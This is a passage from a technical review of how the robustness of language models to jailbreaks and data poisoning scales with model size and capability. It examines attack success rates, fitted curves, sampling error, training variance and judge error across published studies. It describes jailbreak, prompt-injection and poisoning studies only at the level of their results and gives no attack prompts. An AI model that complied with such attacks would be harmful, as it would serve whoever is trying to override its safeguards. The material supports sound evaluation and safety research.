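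The curves fitted most targets reasonably well. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 targets also closely matched the results for closed models from Google and OpenAI that were not used in the fit. Few robustness fits have been tested this way. All of the closed models were more capable than any of the attackers.

Four targets, the three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were far more robust than the general pattern would predict from their test scores. Panfilov and colleagues attributed this to unusually heavy safety training and left the four models out of their forecast.

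#### The forecast

The forecast concerns human attackers, whose ability stays fixed while models improve. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human corresponds to an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and used a median curve with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. In the formula above, that b gives an ASR of 31% at equal capability. But their published curves for the 23 targets left after the exclusions have a median b of 1.23, which gives 77%. The figures agree much better if −0.79 is the gap at which half of the attacks succeed. The table gives results for both readings of −0.79.

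| Target's MMLU-Pro score | ASR if −0.79 is b | ASR if −0.79 is the halfway gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 91% | 99% |
| 80% | 64% | 94% |
| 90% | 30% | 79% |
| 95% | 11% | 51% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 6% |

Human attacks become ineffective in both columns, but at quite different times. The log-odds also stretch the top of the scale, so moving from 95% to 99% changes the gap as much as moving from 60% to 89%. Small errors in the test scores of very capable models therefore change the forecast a lot.

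A future model's b is also unknown. Among the published curves, the attack success rate at equal capability ranges from 1.6% for the smallest Llama 2 to 95% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The forecast also treats a human as a language model with a high test score, although the best attacker in the study scored only 62%. New attack methods could shift the curve, as the stronger ones among the four methods did.

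#### Why a test score may work better

The same parameter count can give different capability in different generations of models. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 33% on MMLU-Pro, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion scored 31%. These two models would be 1.7 decades apart on a plot against size but are close together on a plot against capability. A test score also reflects training data and methods, and it is available for closed models whose size is secret. It can also describe attacker and target on the same scale when the attacker is a human, who has no parameter count.

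A plausible mechanism is that a more capable model may be better at recognising the purpose of a disguised request, and a more capable attacker may be better at disguising it. The attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

A test score does not measure how well a model is defended. More capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have had more practice at safety training. If so, part of the apparent effect of capability comes from that training. The early Llama models had strong defences despite modest scores, so defence does not always rise with capability.

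### Sorting the disagreements

The main studies differ in what they varied and in what they fitted.

| Study | Models | Fitted curve | Larger or more capable models are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Howe and colleagues, classifiers | 10 Pythia, 5 Qwen2.5 | None against size | More robust on some tasks |
| Howe and colleagues, chat models | 5 Qwen2.5 | None against size | More robust |
| *HarmBench* | 6 families, 7 to 70 billion | None | No different |
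| Ganguli and colleagues | 3 sizes of 4 types | None | More robust for one type, on one measure |
| Wu and colleagues | 5 distilled DeepSeek | None | Less robust under most attacks |
| Yin and colleagues | 5 Qwen3, 4 Gemma-3 | None | Mostly less robust |
| Wan and colleagues | 3 Tk-Instruct | None | Less robust in one of two experiments |
| Bowen and colleagues | 24 in 8 series | Line in log N | Less robust, except Gemma-2 |
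| Panfilov and colleagues | 29 targets | Logistic in the capability gap | More robust, with 4 exceptions |

**Attack.** The strength of the attacker can decide whether a target model's size seems to affect its robustness. The next table uses the constants from Panfilov and colleagues' curves to calculate this for the seven Qwen2.5 targets. It compares a weak attacker, Vicuna-7B, which scored 21% on MMLU-Pro, with their strongest, which scored 62%.

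| Qwen2.5 target | ASR, weak attacker | ASR, strong attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 84% | 97% |
| 1.5 billion | 55% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 59% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 59% | 99% |
| 14 billion | 41% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 35% | 97% |
| 72 billion | 27% | 94% |

Tests on the same seven models would show robustness improving greatly with size against the weak attacker, but almost no effect of size against the strong one, because nearly every strong attack succeeds. The effect of size may also depend on the kind of attack. Better instruction-following can make a model more vulnerable to hidden instructions, which work only if the model follows them, but it may also help the model obey its safety rules.

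**Training.** *HarmBench* and the DeepSeek study used the same requests and some of the same attacks, so they probably disagree because they tested different models. Size seems to help most where models have had safety training that larger ones can learn more from, as with the Qwen2.5 chat models and Anthropic's assistants. Learning more from training is a disadvantage when the data are poisoned, which would explain why the poisoning studies mostly find larger models more vulnerable. Howe and colleagues varied model size and the amount of adversarial training independently, and their larger classifiers learned more from each example. Bowen and colleagues suggest faster learning as one possible cause of their poisoning results, but they did not test it.

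Some metrics measure only a model's willingness to do harm, while others also measure its skill. Bowen and colleagues' scores measure both, because a harmful answer earns more if it is specific and convincing. Two models that have lost their refusals to the same degree can therefore get different scores, with the more capable one looking easier to poison. The copyright requests in *HarmBench* have the same effect, as does a ranking test given to a model that cannot rank. A fair comparison across model sizes would report willingness and skill separately, and include each model's behavior when it is not under attack.

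## What a handful of model sizes can and cannot determine

Most of the language-model studies have three to five sizes per family. Pal's study is typical, with three sizes of Qwen2.5. His jailbreak prompts succeeded 70.8% of the time against the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 51.2% against the 7-billion-parameter model and 12.6% against the 72-billion-parameter model. Pal fitted a least-squares line to the three points but made no forecast from it. The largest model in his study, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the largest Qwen2.5. We can easily calculate what the usual curves would predict for a Qwen2.5 model of that size.

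### Five curves through three points

In the formulas below, N is in billions of parameters and the ASR is in percent, except in the logistic, which uses p, the ASR as a fraction. All the fits use ordinary least squares. As is common, the power law without a floor is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the ASR, and the logistic is a straight line fitted to the log-odds.

| Curve | Fitted formula | Largest miss (points) | ASR at 32 billion | ASR at 671 billion |
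| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line in log N | 66.3 − 26.7 log₁₀ N | 7.5 | 26% | −9% |
| Power law | 67.2 N^−0.342 | 17 | 21% | 7% |
| Logistic | ln(p/(1−p)) = 0.70 − 1.30 log₁₀ N | 11 | 22% | 5% |
| Inverse square root | 21.0 + 37.5/√N | 16 | 28% | 22% |
| Power law plus constant | 85.2 − 18.1 N^0.325 | 0 | 29% | −65% |

Pal did not test the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The five curves agree fairly well at that size, with estimates between 21% and 29%. At 671 billion parameters, the estimates range from −65% to 22%, and two of the five are negative, which is impossible.

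The curve that passes through all three points gives the worst forecast. The measured ASR falls by 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters between the two smaller models, and by 38 points between the two larger ones. A curve with a floor flattens as models grow, so y = c + aN^b can match this steepening decline only if the exponent b is positive and the coefficient a is negative. The constant c is then the ASR of a model with no parameters instead of a floor. The curve falls ever faster and crosses zero at about 118 billion parameters.

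An exact fit also reproduces the noise in the data. With 400 prompts, the ASR of the 7-billion-parameter model has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 5 points. If Pal had measured 46.2% instead of 51.2%, the exact curve would predict −35% at 671 billion parameters. If Pal had measured 56.2%, it would predict −116%. The same changes move the straight line's forecast by only about 2 points either way.

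The inverse square root curve has a floor of 21%, although the 72-billion-parameter model already has an ASR of 12.6%. Someone who saw only the published floor might conclude that no Qwen2.5 model could get below 21%.

The prediction depends on the fitting method as well as the type of curve. Minimising errors in the ASR itself instead of in its logarithm changes the power law to 62.7 N^−0.234, which predicts 14% at 671 billion parameters, twice the figure in the table. Li and colleagues found that fitting in logarithms was very common in the scaling-law papers they surveyed, though they generally advise against it.

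DeepSeek-V3's measured ASR of 12.0% does not favour any of the five curves as a description of Qwen2.5, although it is closest to the 14% from the second version of the power law. DeepSeek-V3 comes from another developer, with different training data and safety training, and its parameter count is not directly comparable because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Models of similar size from different families can also be much further apart in ASR than most of these forecasts. In Pal's tests, Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an ASR of 25.4%, and Llama-3.2-3B had 53.8%.

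### Degrees of freedom

A straight line always fits two points exactly. With three points the line can miss, and the misses are the only evidence of how far individual models stray from the trend. Statisticians measure this evidence in degrees of freedom, the number of points minus the number of fitted constants. A straight line has two constants, so three points leave one degree of freedom. The power law plus constant has three constants, so it leaves none. Its perfect fit is therefore not evidence for the curve, and an error margin can't be calculated from the data.

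The straight line misses the three measurements by −3.5, +7.5 and −4.0 points. The squares of these misses add up to 85.1. Dividing this sum by the one degree of freedom and taking the square root gives an estimated scatter of 9.2 points. The squared distances of the model sizes from their average, measured in decades, add up to 2.33. The standard error of the slope is 9.2/√2.33, or 6.0 points per decade.

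A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate when there is plenty of data, but 12.7 standard errors when there is only one degree of freedom, because the scatter is then estimated very poorly. If the three models happened to lie unusually close to a line, the estimated scatter would be far too small, and the large multiplier, known as t, allows for that. The slope is −27 points per decade, with an interval from about −103 to +50. At the 95% level, a researcher with only these three points cannot rule out that larger Qwen2.5 models are easier to attack.

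A forecast for one new model is even less certain, because that model will itself deviate from the trend. At 671 billion parameters, the line's 95% prediction interval runs from −215% to +197%. The logistic curve stays between 0% and 100%, but its interval covers nearly that whole range, from well under 0.001% to 99.99%.

### R² and the correlation needed

The straight line has an R² of 0.95, so it accounts for 95% of the variation in the three ASRs. Their squared distances from their average add up to 1,754, and their squared distances from the line add up to 85, so R² is 1 − 85/1,754.

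A line fitted to only three points can easily reach a high R². The next table gives the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level and the corresponding R². The last column gives the chance of an R² of 0.95 or more if size had no effect and the ASRs were normally distributed around a common mean.

| Model sizes | Degrees of freedom | Correlation needed | R² needed | Chance of R² ≥ 0.95 with no trend |
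| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 14% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.950 | 0.90 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.878 | 0.77 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 6 | 0.707 | 0.50 | 0.004% |

The correlation between log size and ASR in the Qwen2.5 data is −0.975 (R² = 0.95), which is not statistically significant at the 5% level with three points but would be with four. An R² of 0.95 is therefore much weaker evidence of a trend in a study of three sizes than in a study of eight, and it is of little use without the number of points.

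These thresholds also assume that the researcher chose the models and the curve before seeing the results. The reported fit in *Bigger Is Safer* would pass the test for three points, but it excludes the model that broke the trend. Trying several curve types and publishing the one with the highest R² also makes a fit more likely to pass, because the degrees of freedom don't account for the choice among curves.

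### A nearly perfect line

Pal's three Llama models show how misleading a good fit can be. Their attack success rates were 65.6% at 1 billion parameters, 53.8% at 3 billion and 17.4% at 70 billion. A straight line in the logarithm of parameter count passes within half a percentage point of all three, with an R² of 0.9998. The fitted rate falls by 26 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters (95% interval 21 to 31), so the slope is statistically significant even with only three models.

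The interval is narrow partly by luck. Sampling of prompts alone gives each ASR a standard error of about 2 points, so even if the true values lay exactly on a line, the measured values would usually fall farther from it than these do. They would fit this closely only about one time in six. The error is estimated from the scatter around the fitted line, so the small scatter here produces a small estimated error.

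The line fits almost perfectly, but it isn't usable for forecasting because it reaches zero at about 325 billion parameters and gives −8% at 671 billion. The other curves with two constants give 6% (logistic), 9% (power law) and 17% (inverse square root) at that size.

### What the three sizes do show

Even without a fitted curve, Pal's Qwen2.5 results show that the 72-billion-parameter model resisted these prompts much better than the two smaller models. The ASR fell by 58 points between the smallest and largest models, about ten times the margin of error for a difference between two tests of 400 prompts.

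This is compatible with the very wide interval for the slope, because the two calculations are for different questions. If a researcher tested the same three models again with 400 new prompts of the same kind, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval for the slope of about −29 to −24. The interval from −103 to +50 is for a trend that also applies to other sizes, and it allows each model to differ from that trend for reasons specific to that model. A forecast for an untested model needs the wider kind of interval, and error bars calculated only from the number of prompts will make such a forecast look far too certain.

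The Qwen2.5 data suggest that sampling error does not fully explain the gaps between the fitted curves and the measurements. The line misses the 7-billion-parameter model by 7.5 points, and the other two-constant curves miss it by more. Together, the line's misses are about four times what sampling error would normally produce. Either the true trend is not straight and the ASR falls faster in larger models, or the 7-billion-parameter model is unusually easy to attack for its size. These explanations lead to different forecasts, and three points are too few to tell which is right.

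Combining families helps if a researcher is willing to assume that they have something in common. A fit to both of Pal's families can give each its own level and a shared slope, as Bowen and colleagues did in their poisoning study. This fit estimates three constants from six points, leaving three degrees of freedom. The shared slope is −26.5 points per decade, with an interval from −35 to −18. That is good evidence of a decline within the range Pal tested, but he ran the small and large models on different systems, so size may not account for all of the decline.

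The shared slope does not help much with the forecast, because even with a narrower interval we would not know which type of curve to extend. Testing more sizes of the same family would be more informative. If Pal had tested all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and found the same scatter, the margin on the family's own slope would have been about 13 points per decade instead of 77.

### How precisely a few sizes fix an exponent

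A researcher can calculate the likely error in an exponent before testing any models. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, gives the formula for a power law fitted as a straight line on logarithmic axes. With m model sizes spread evenly over R decades, the 95% interval extends on each side of the estimated exponent by

half-width = t · σ / √S, where S = (R ln 10)² · m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1)).

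σ is the scatter of the points around the line in natural logarithms, so a σ of 0.1 means that they typically lie about 10% above or below it. The multiplier t depends on the m − 2 degrees of freedom. S is the sum of the squared distances of the sizes' natural logarithms from their average. When the m sizes are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, neighbouring sizes are R ln 10/(m − 1) apart, and S is the square of that gap times m(m² − 1)/12.

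For a range of two decades, such as 0.7 to 70 billion parameters, the formula gives the values below. The last column uses a σ of 0.15, which is the sampling error alone for an ASR of 10% measured on 400 prompts. The standard error in that case is 1.5 percentage points, or 15% of the ASR.

| Model sizes | t | Half-width | σ needed for a half-width of 0.1 | Half-width if σ = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
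| 3 | 12.7 | 3.9σ | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 1.25σ | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.87σ | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 0.63σ | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Going from three model sizes to four cuts the half-width by more than two thirds, almost entirely because t is smaller. Each further size helps less. A wider range of sizes also helps, because the half-width is inversely proportional to the number of decades the sizes span. Five sizes over four decades would give a half-width of 0.44σ, smaller than seven sizes over two decades would give.

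The last column is a best case because it assumes that the true ASRs lie exactly on a power law, so the only scatter comes from the prompts. Under that assumption, five sizes could distinguish an exponent of one half from one quarter if the curve had no floor. Real models scatter more. Pal's three Qwen2.5 models scatter around the power law with σ = 0.48, and their exponent is −0.34, with an interval from −2.1 to +1.4.

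A small error in the exponent also affects the forecast more as the new model gets further from the middle of the tested range. When the tested sizes cover two decades, a model ten times larger than the largest is two decades from the middle. With five sizes and a σ of 0.15, the error in the exponent alone could then change the forecast by a factor of 10^(0.13 × 2), or 1.8, in either direction. If the forecast is 5%, the true value could be anywhere from 2.7% to 9%, before adding the error in the curve's overall level and the new model's own scatter.

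Canale also fitted an exponent to robustness data, using results that Howe and colleagues had released for Pythia classifiers adversarially trained to detect spam. For each run, he found how much computation the defender had used by the time the attack success rate fell to 10%. He registered this method before looking at the outcomes. The fit covered eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs at each. The defender's computation grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computation, or 2.6 to 6 times as much across the interval. When any one size was left out, the exponent stayed between 0.55 and 0.66.

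This is one of the better-determined exponents in the robustness literature, but it may be too low. Howe and colleagues gave small models more rounds of training than large ones, to spend similar amounts of computation at every size, and this may have overstated the computation needed to defend small models. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but they are too few to give a useful exponent. For those four, Canale found an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, and a negative exponent would mean that larger models need less computation.

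The two runs at each size are also less informative than two extra sizes would be. They show how results vary with the random choices made in training, but both share any peculiarity of that size. Canale recommends estimating error margins by resampling whole sizes as well as runs and prompts, since a poor fit shows up as differences between sizes. His case study had too few runs to estimate the scatter well. He reports a σ of 0.59, which means the computation a typical run needed differed from the curve's prediction by a factor of about 1.8. With that much scatter, three sizes spanning a hundredfold range would have given an exponent accurate to plus or minus 2.3.

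### The Chinchilla fit

Fits to hundreds of training runs can also be ambiguous, especially when the formula has a floor. One of the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their language models is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results for 245 of these models from a published graph by reading each dot's position and colour. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

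| Constant | Original fit | New fit | Standard error of the new fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The new value of B is five times the old one, yet the two formulas predict similar losses for models like those in the data. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the original formula gives a loss of 2.18 and the new fit gives 2.20, a difference of 0.7%. In the new fit, the higher floor and larger B offset the effect of the larger β.

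The two fits imply very different training ratios, however. At Chinchilla's scale, the best ratio is about 70 training tokens per parameter under the original constants and about 20 under the new ones. Hoffmann and colleagues used a ratio of about 20 for Chinchilla. They had also estimated the best ratio in two other ways, and both estimates agreed with 20, so Chinchilla's success did not depend on the faulty fit.

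The original paper also reported an exponent for how fast model size should grow with computation, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would need about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. A lead author on the original paper explained that the program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the result was so small that the search for the best constants stopped too early. The search also stopped too early each time the researchers refitted the formula to resampled data to measure its uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked precise.

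The printed paper also rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, this makes the data term about 13% too large, because the formula raises a very large number to the power β.

### Equally good fits

The Chinchilla error had a clear cause, and a better search fixes it. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examines how much fits that match the data equally well still disagree. It uses four published sets of language-model results, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and 149 runs of models with 17 million to 17 billion parameters.

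The usual fitting method starts from many sets of constants, improves each one step by step and keeps the best. For each dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei ran it from 3,125 starting points and recorded how closely the best curve fit the data. They then searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well but gave the highest or lowest predictions for training runs 300 times larger than any in the dataset. Depending on the dataset, the two extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. The true range may be wider, because they could not search every combination of constants.

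Some of this spread comes from imperfect searching. The standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible fit. Starting the search from more points generally narrowed the range, but for the Llama 3 data, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than the one from 3,125.

Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method to separate poor searching from real ambiguity. It covers all combinations of constants within set limits by dividing them into boxes and calculating the best match any curve in each box could achieve. If that is worse than a match already found, the method discards the whole box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the calculation. They rewrote the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses, so two opposite corners of a box give the lowest and highest losses that any curve in it can predict.

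They applied this method to a simulated dataset and a formula with three constants. Two curves were within 1% of the best possible fit but differed 75-fold in the computation needed to reach a given loss, again at 300 times the largest training run. A better search cannot remove this ambiguity, because both curves already fit almost as well as the best one.

The disagreement looks larger when measured in computation than in loss. These curves are nearly flat for large models, so a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in computation. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, using 14 times as much computation as Chinchilla, split equally between model size and data, lowers the loss by only 3%, and using 146 times as much lowers it by less than 5%.

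Anyone who asks how large a model must be to reach a certain ASR faces the same problem. The curves fitted to Pal's three Qwen2.5 models give these answers for an ASR of 5%:

| Curve | Parameters needed for an ASR of 5% |
| --- | --- |
| Power law plus constant | 98 billion |
| Line in log N | 195 billion |
| Logistic | 650 billion |
| Power law, fitted to the logarithm of the ASR | 2 trillion |
| Power law, fitted to the ASR itself | 50 trillion |
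| Inverse square root | No size is enough |

Mlodozeniec and Frei did not estimate how likely each curve is, so the spread they found is not a confidence interval. They also left out the random variation between training runs, and including it could widen the range. A forecast can still be accurate when the data fit a wide range of curves. One of their four datasets comes from Delphi, whose developers made a very accurate forecast for a much larger model. But a curve's close match to the small models is not enough to show in advance that its forecast will be accurate.

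### Floors estimated from small models

The floor is usually the hardest constant to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to language models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They drew several independent samples of 128 training runs and fitted a curve to each. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors and their predictions for much larger models varied widely.

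A sample of 128 runs gives fewer than 128 useful points on the curve. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, so most of the runs go into finding good settings, and the curve depends on the best results. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 settings at each scale, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw a clear trend but could not extrapolate it well, and they needed 256 for an accurate law. Even then, they had only four model sizes from which to estimate the floor.

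In Lourie and colleagues' main example, which of two designs would do better depended on the choice of floor. The designs differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Pre-norm models have these layers before each main processing step, and post-norm models have them after it. Lourie and colleagues trained over 1,500 models, but at only three sizes. They fitted the curves to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them against models with 134 million.

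Pre-norm did better than post-norm over the range Lourie and colleagues tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some larger size. When they fitted one floor for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both versions predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well, so that check could not settle which was right. They preferred pre-norm because it was ahead where they had data and was easier to train, and did not rely on the floors.

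Comparing two defences by their fitted floors would present the same difficulty, and probably a worse one, because ASR is usually noisier than loss. Whichever defence happened to get the lower floor would appear better at very large sizes, even if the two were indistinguishable at every size tested.

### What scaling-law papers report

Readers often cannot check how much a published curve depends on such choices. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 gave a numerical scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted it. Only 19 provided their analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or the models. Most papers that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50, and most of the 51 did not meaningfully test their law. Only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

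Li and colleagues then refitted scaling laws to three datasets, changing one choice at a time. The datasets were the reconstructed Chinchilla data, results from an earlier study with models of up to 901 million parameters, and results from their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Every choice they examined affected the result in at least some cases. For example, when they fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data and started the search from the constants Hoffmann and colleagues had published, they ended up with almost the same constants, but a wider search found different constants that fit the data better. A researcher who starts from a well-known result may therefore appear to confirm it.

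The selection of models mattered just as much. Leaving out models with more than about 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted best ratio of data to model size. In another test, Li and colleagues found that the law recommended fewer than 18 training tokens per parameter for large training runs when they fitted it only to models with at most 18, and more than 22 when they fitted it only to models with at least 22.

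Researchers who study the robustness of released language models have even less control over which sizes they test, because the developer decides which sizes exist. They can't test a Qwen2.5 curve beyond 72 billion parameters, for example, because the family has no larger model.

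## Errors and differences hidden in each data point

A point on a plot of ASR against model size usually stands for one trained model, tested once and scored by one judge. The error bar, if there is one, normally reflects only the variation from the choice of prompts. A second model trained in the same way would have a somewhat different ASR, as would the same model scored by another judge. Models of different sizes also tend to differ in other ways.

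### Sampling error

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each of n independent prompts, the measured ASR has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For 400 prompts and an ASR of 50%, this is 2.5 percentage points. The table gives 95% intervals by Wilson's method, which Pal also used. These intervals never go below 0% or above 100%.

| Measured ASR, 400 prompts | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
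| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45.1% to 54.9% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 16.4% to 24.2% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 7.4% to 13.3% | 1.8 |
| 2% | 1.0% to 3.9% | 3.8 |

Low failure rates have the widest uncertainty intervals on logarithmic axes, even though their intervals are the narrowest in percentage points. The most robust models, which are often the largest, are therefore the least certain points in a power-law fit.

Very small tests can mislead badly. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) measured how often language models controlling a simulated robot obeyed instructions planted in the robot's inputs. One attack on one model had a success rate of 100% after five trials and 61% after 100. This is not very surprising, since an attack with a true success rate of 61% succeeds five times out of five in about one test in twelve.

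Some sampling error arises because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped between random seeds at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt once put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category. Many of these errors cancel in an average over hundreds of prompts, and using more prompts or more replies per prompt reduces the rest.

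### Training luck

Testing a model on more prompts cannot show how a second model trained the same way would have behaved. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this with 150 models of one billion parameters each. For each of 25 selections of training text, they took three base models from separate pretraining runs, which differed only in the random seed that sets the initial parameters and the order of the text. They then post-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples, including refusals, in different orders.

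Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers counted any coherent reply other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak. They then divided the variance in the models' average success rates among three sources.

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% | 3.5 points |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% | 2.7 points |
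| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% | 2.1 points |

The shares allow for the judge's errors, while the standard deviations are on the judge's own scale. The intervals are wide because they are based on only 25 recipes, and they overlap so much that the order of the three sources is uncertain. With a second judge, the shares were 23%, 49% and 28%.

If a family uses one recipe at every size, differences between recipes don't scatter its points, but sampling error and variation between models trained with the same recipe still do. In this study, the two together typically put a single model 3.4 points from its recipe's average. Sampling error was only 0.15 points, so nearly all of that distance was real variation between models.

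A typical test has both kinds of error, so the next table combines the 3.4 points with the sampling error for an ASR near 50%. It assumes that each model gets its own set of prompts.

| Prompts per model | Standard error, one model | Standard error, average of three pretraining runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 4.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.7 points | 2.1 points |
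| 6,400 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| No limit | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |

Testing three models on 100 prompts each gives about the same precision as testing one model on 6,400. Testing a single model on more than 400 prompts adds little precision, because the remaining error comes from differences between that model and others like it.

Fixing the random seed removes little of the difference between training runs. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and small arithmetic differences between runs on GPUs still produced different models. On a scale where 1 means two models fail on exactly the same prompts, the repeats scored 0.84 against the original and each other. Runs with different seeds scored 0.81, and copies that shared a base model scored 0.985.

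They also trained 12 models at each of three sizes with the same recipe, using three pretraining runs per size and four post-training seeds per run. The differences among models of the same size show how much chance in training can shift the points on a plot of robustness against model size.

| Parameters | Lowest ASR | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | 74.6% | 78.4% | 80.5% |
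| 300 million | 63.5% | 70.3% | 77.5% |
| 1 billion | 46.2% | 49.1% | 51.9% |

The averages fall faster as the models grow. But a researcher with only one model per size might have gotten 80.5%, 63.5% and 51.9%, a curve that levels off on a logarithmic size axis. With 74.6%, 77.5% and 46.2%, the same recipe would seem to peak at the middle size. These examples use the most extreme results, and the ranges may be somewhat too wide because some of the smaller runs may have been at a different point in their learning-rate schedule when the researchers saved the models.

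Nobody knows whether the figure of 3.4 points also holds for models with 70 billion parameters. If it held for Pal's three Llama models, they would have about a one in ten chance of lying as close to a straight line as they do, compared with one in six if sampling error were the only source of error.

### The judge

To check his judge, Pal had one person re-score about 80 replies from each of his 12 models. Agreement between the person and the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.91 for the largest, and it fell as ASR rose (correlation −0.96). The judge was therefore least reliable on the most vulnerable models, most of which were small. The judge's stated confidence correlated only weakly with kappa (0.31), so it was a poor guide to where the judge was unreliable.

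Kappa does not show whether the judge counted too many successes or too few. Incoherent replies could cause overcounting, because they are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance but may contain fragments that look harmful. They made up 31% of replies from the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 1.4% from the largest. As a stress test, Pal subtracted each model's share of incoherent replies from its ASR, as if the judge had wrongly counted all of them as successes.

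| Measure | As judged | After the stress test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average ASR, small models except Phi-3.5-mini | 61% | 40% |
| Average ASR, large models | 18% | 16% |
| Gap | 44 points | 24 points |
| Qwen2.5 slope per decade | −27 points | −13 points |
| Llama slope per decade | −26 points | −14 points |

The size gap remains but is little more than half as large, and both slopes are roughly halved. The two smaller Qwen2.5 models, which were 20 points apart in the judge's results, are now at 39.7% and 38.9%, so the whole decline comes after 7 billion parameters. The test is deliberately harsh, and some of the incoherent replies were probably never counted as successes, but it shows that uncertainty about the judge can be much larger than the 5-point sampling margin.

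Chang and colleagues found that a judge overcounted successes. Two of them labelled a sample of 400 replies by hand and found a success rate of 29.7%, compared with the judge's 54.9%. The judge identified 97.7% of the real successes but also counted about 37% of the other replies as successes.

The effect on a curve follows from a short formula. If the true ASR is p, and the judge counts a share s of real successes and a share f of real failures as successes, then

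measured ASR = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p.

If a judge marks 97.7% of successful attacks (s = 0.977) and 37% of failed ones (f = 0.37) as successes, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 37% plus 0.61 times the true ASR. If those error rates were the same at every model size, every slope on the measured curve would be 61% of its true value, and the curve could not fall below 37%.

The formula can be solved for p only if s and f are known for the models being tested. A check of 200 replies implies that f was about 7% for six models that the researchers trained on different safety data. A correction measured on one set of models may therefore be wrong for another.

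Judge error also affects whether a jailbreak seems to harm small models more than large ones. Pal tested every request both plainly and inside a jailbreak prompt, and the jailbreak multiplied the odds of success by 6 to 18, with slightly larger effects on small models. He had not measured the judge's error rates, but when he assumed s = 0.90 and f = 0.01, this difference almost vanished.

### Differences that come with size

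The way researchers run a model often depends on how large it is. Pal compressed models with fewer than 8 billion parameters to 4 bits per parameter and ran them on a free online GPU, but used commercial services for the larger ones. The services may have had their own safety filters. The services and the smaller models each used their own settings for choosing words, and one of the smaller models, Phi-3.5-mini, always took the most likely word.

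The estimated effect of size includes any effect of how the models were served. If local serving had added 10 points to the ASR of the two local Qwen2.5 models, removing that effect would change the slope from −27 to −22 points per decade. It would also move the middle model from 7.5 to 4 points above the fitted line, so about half of the apparent bend would come from serving. Pal did not run one model both ways, which would have measured the effect.

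A slow connection can also make a model look more robust than it is. In Dorzhiev's 100-trial test, about 15 runs ended because the service took more than eight seconds to answer, and these counted as failed attacks. Without them, the attack success rate would be about 72% instead of 61%.

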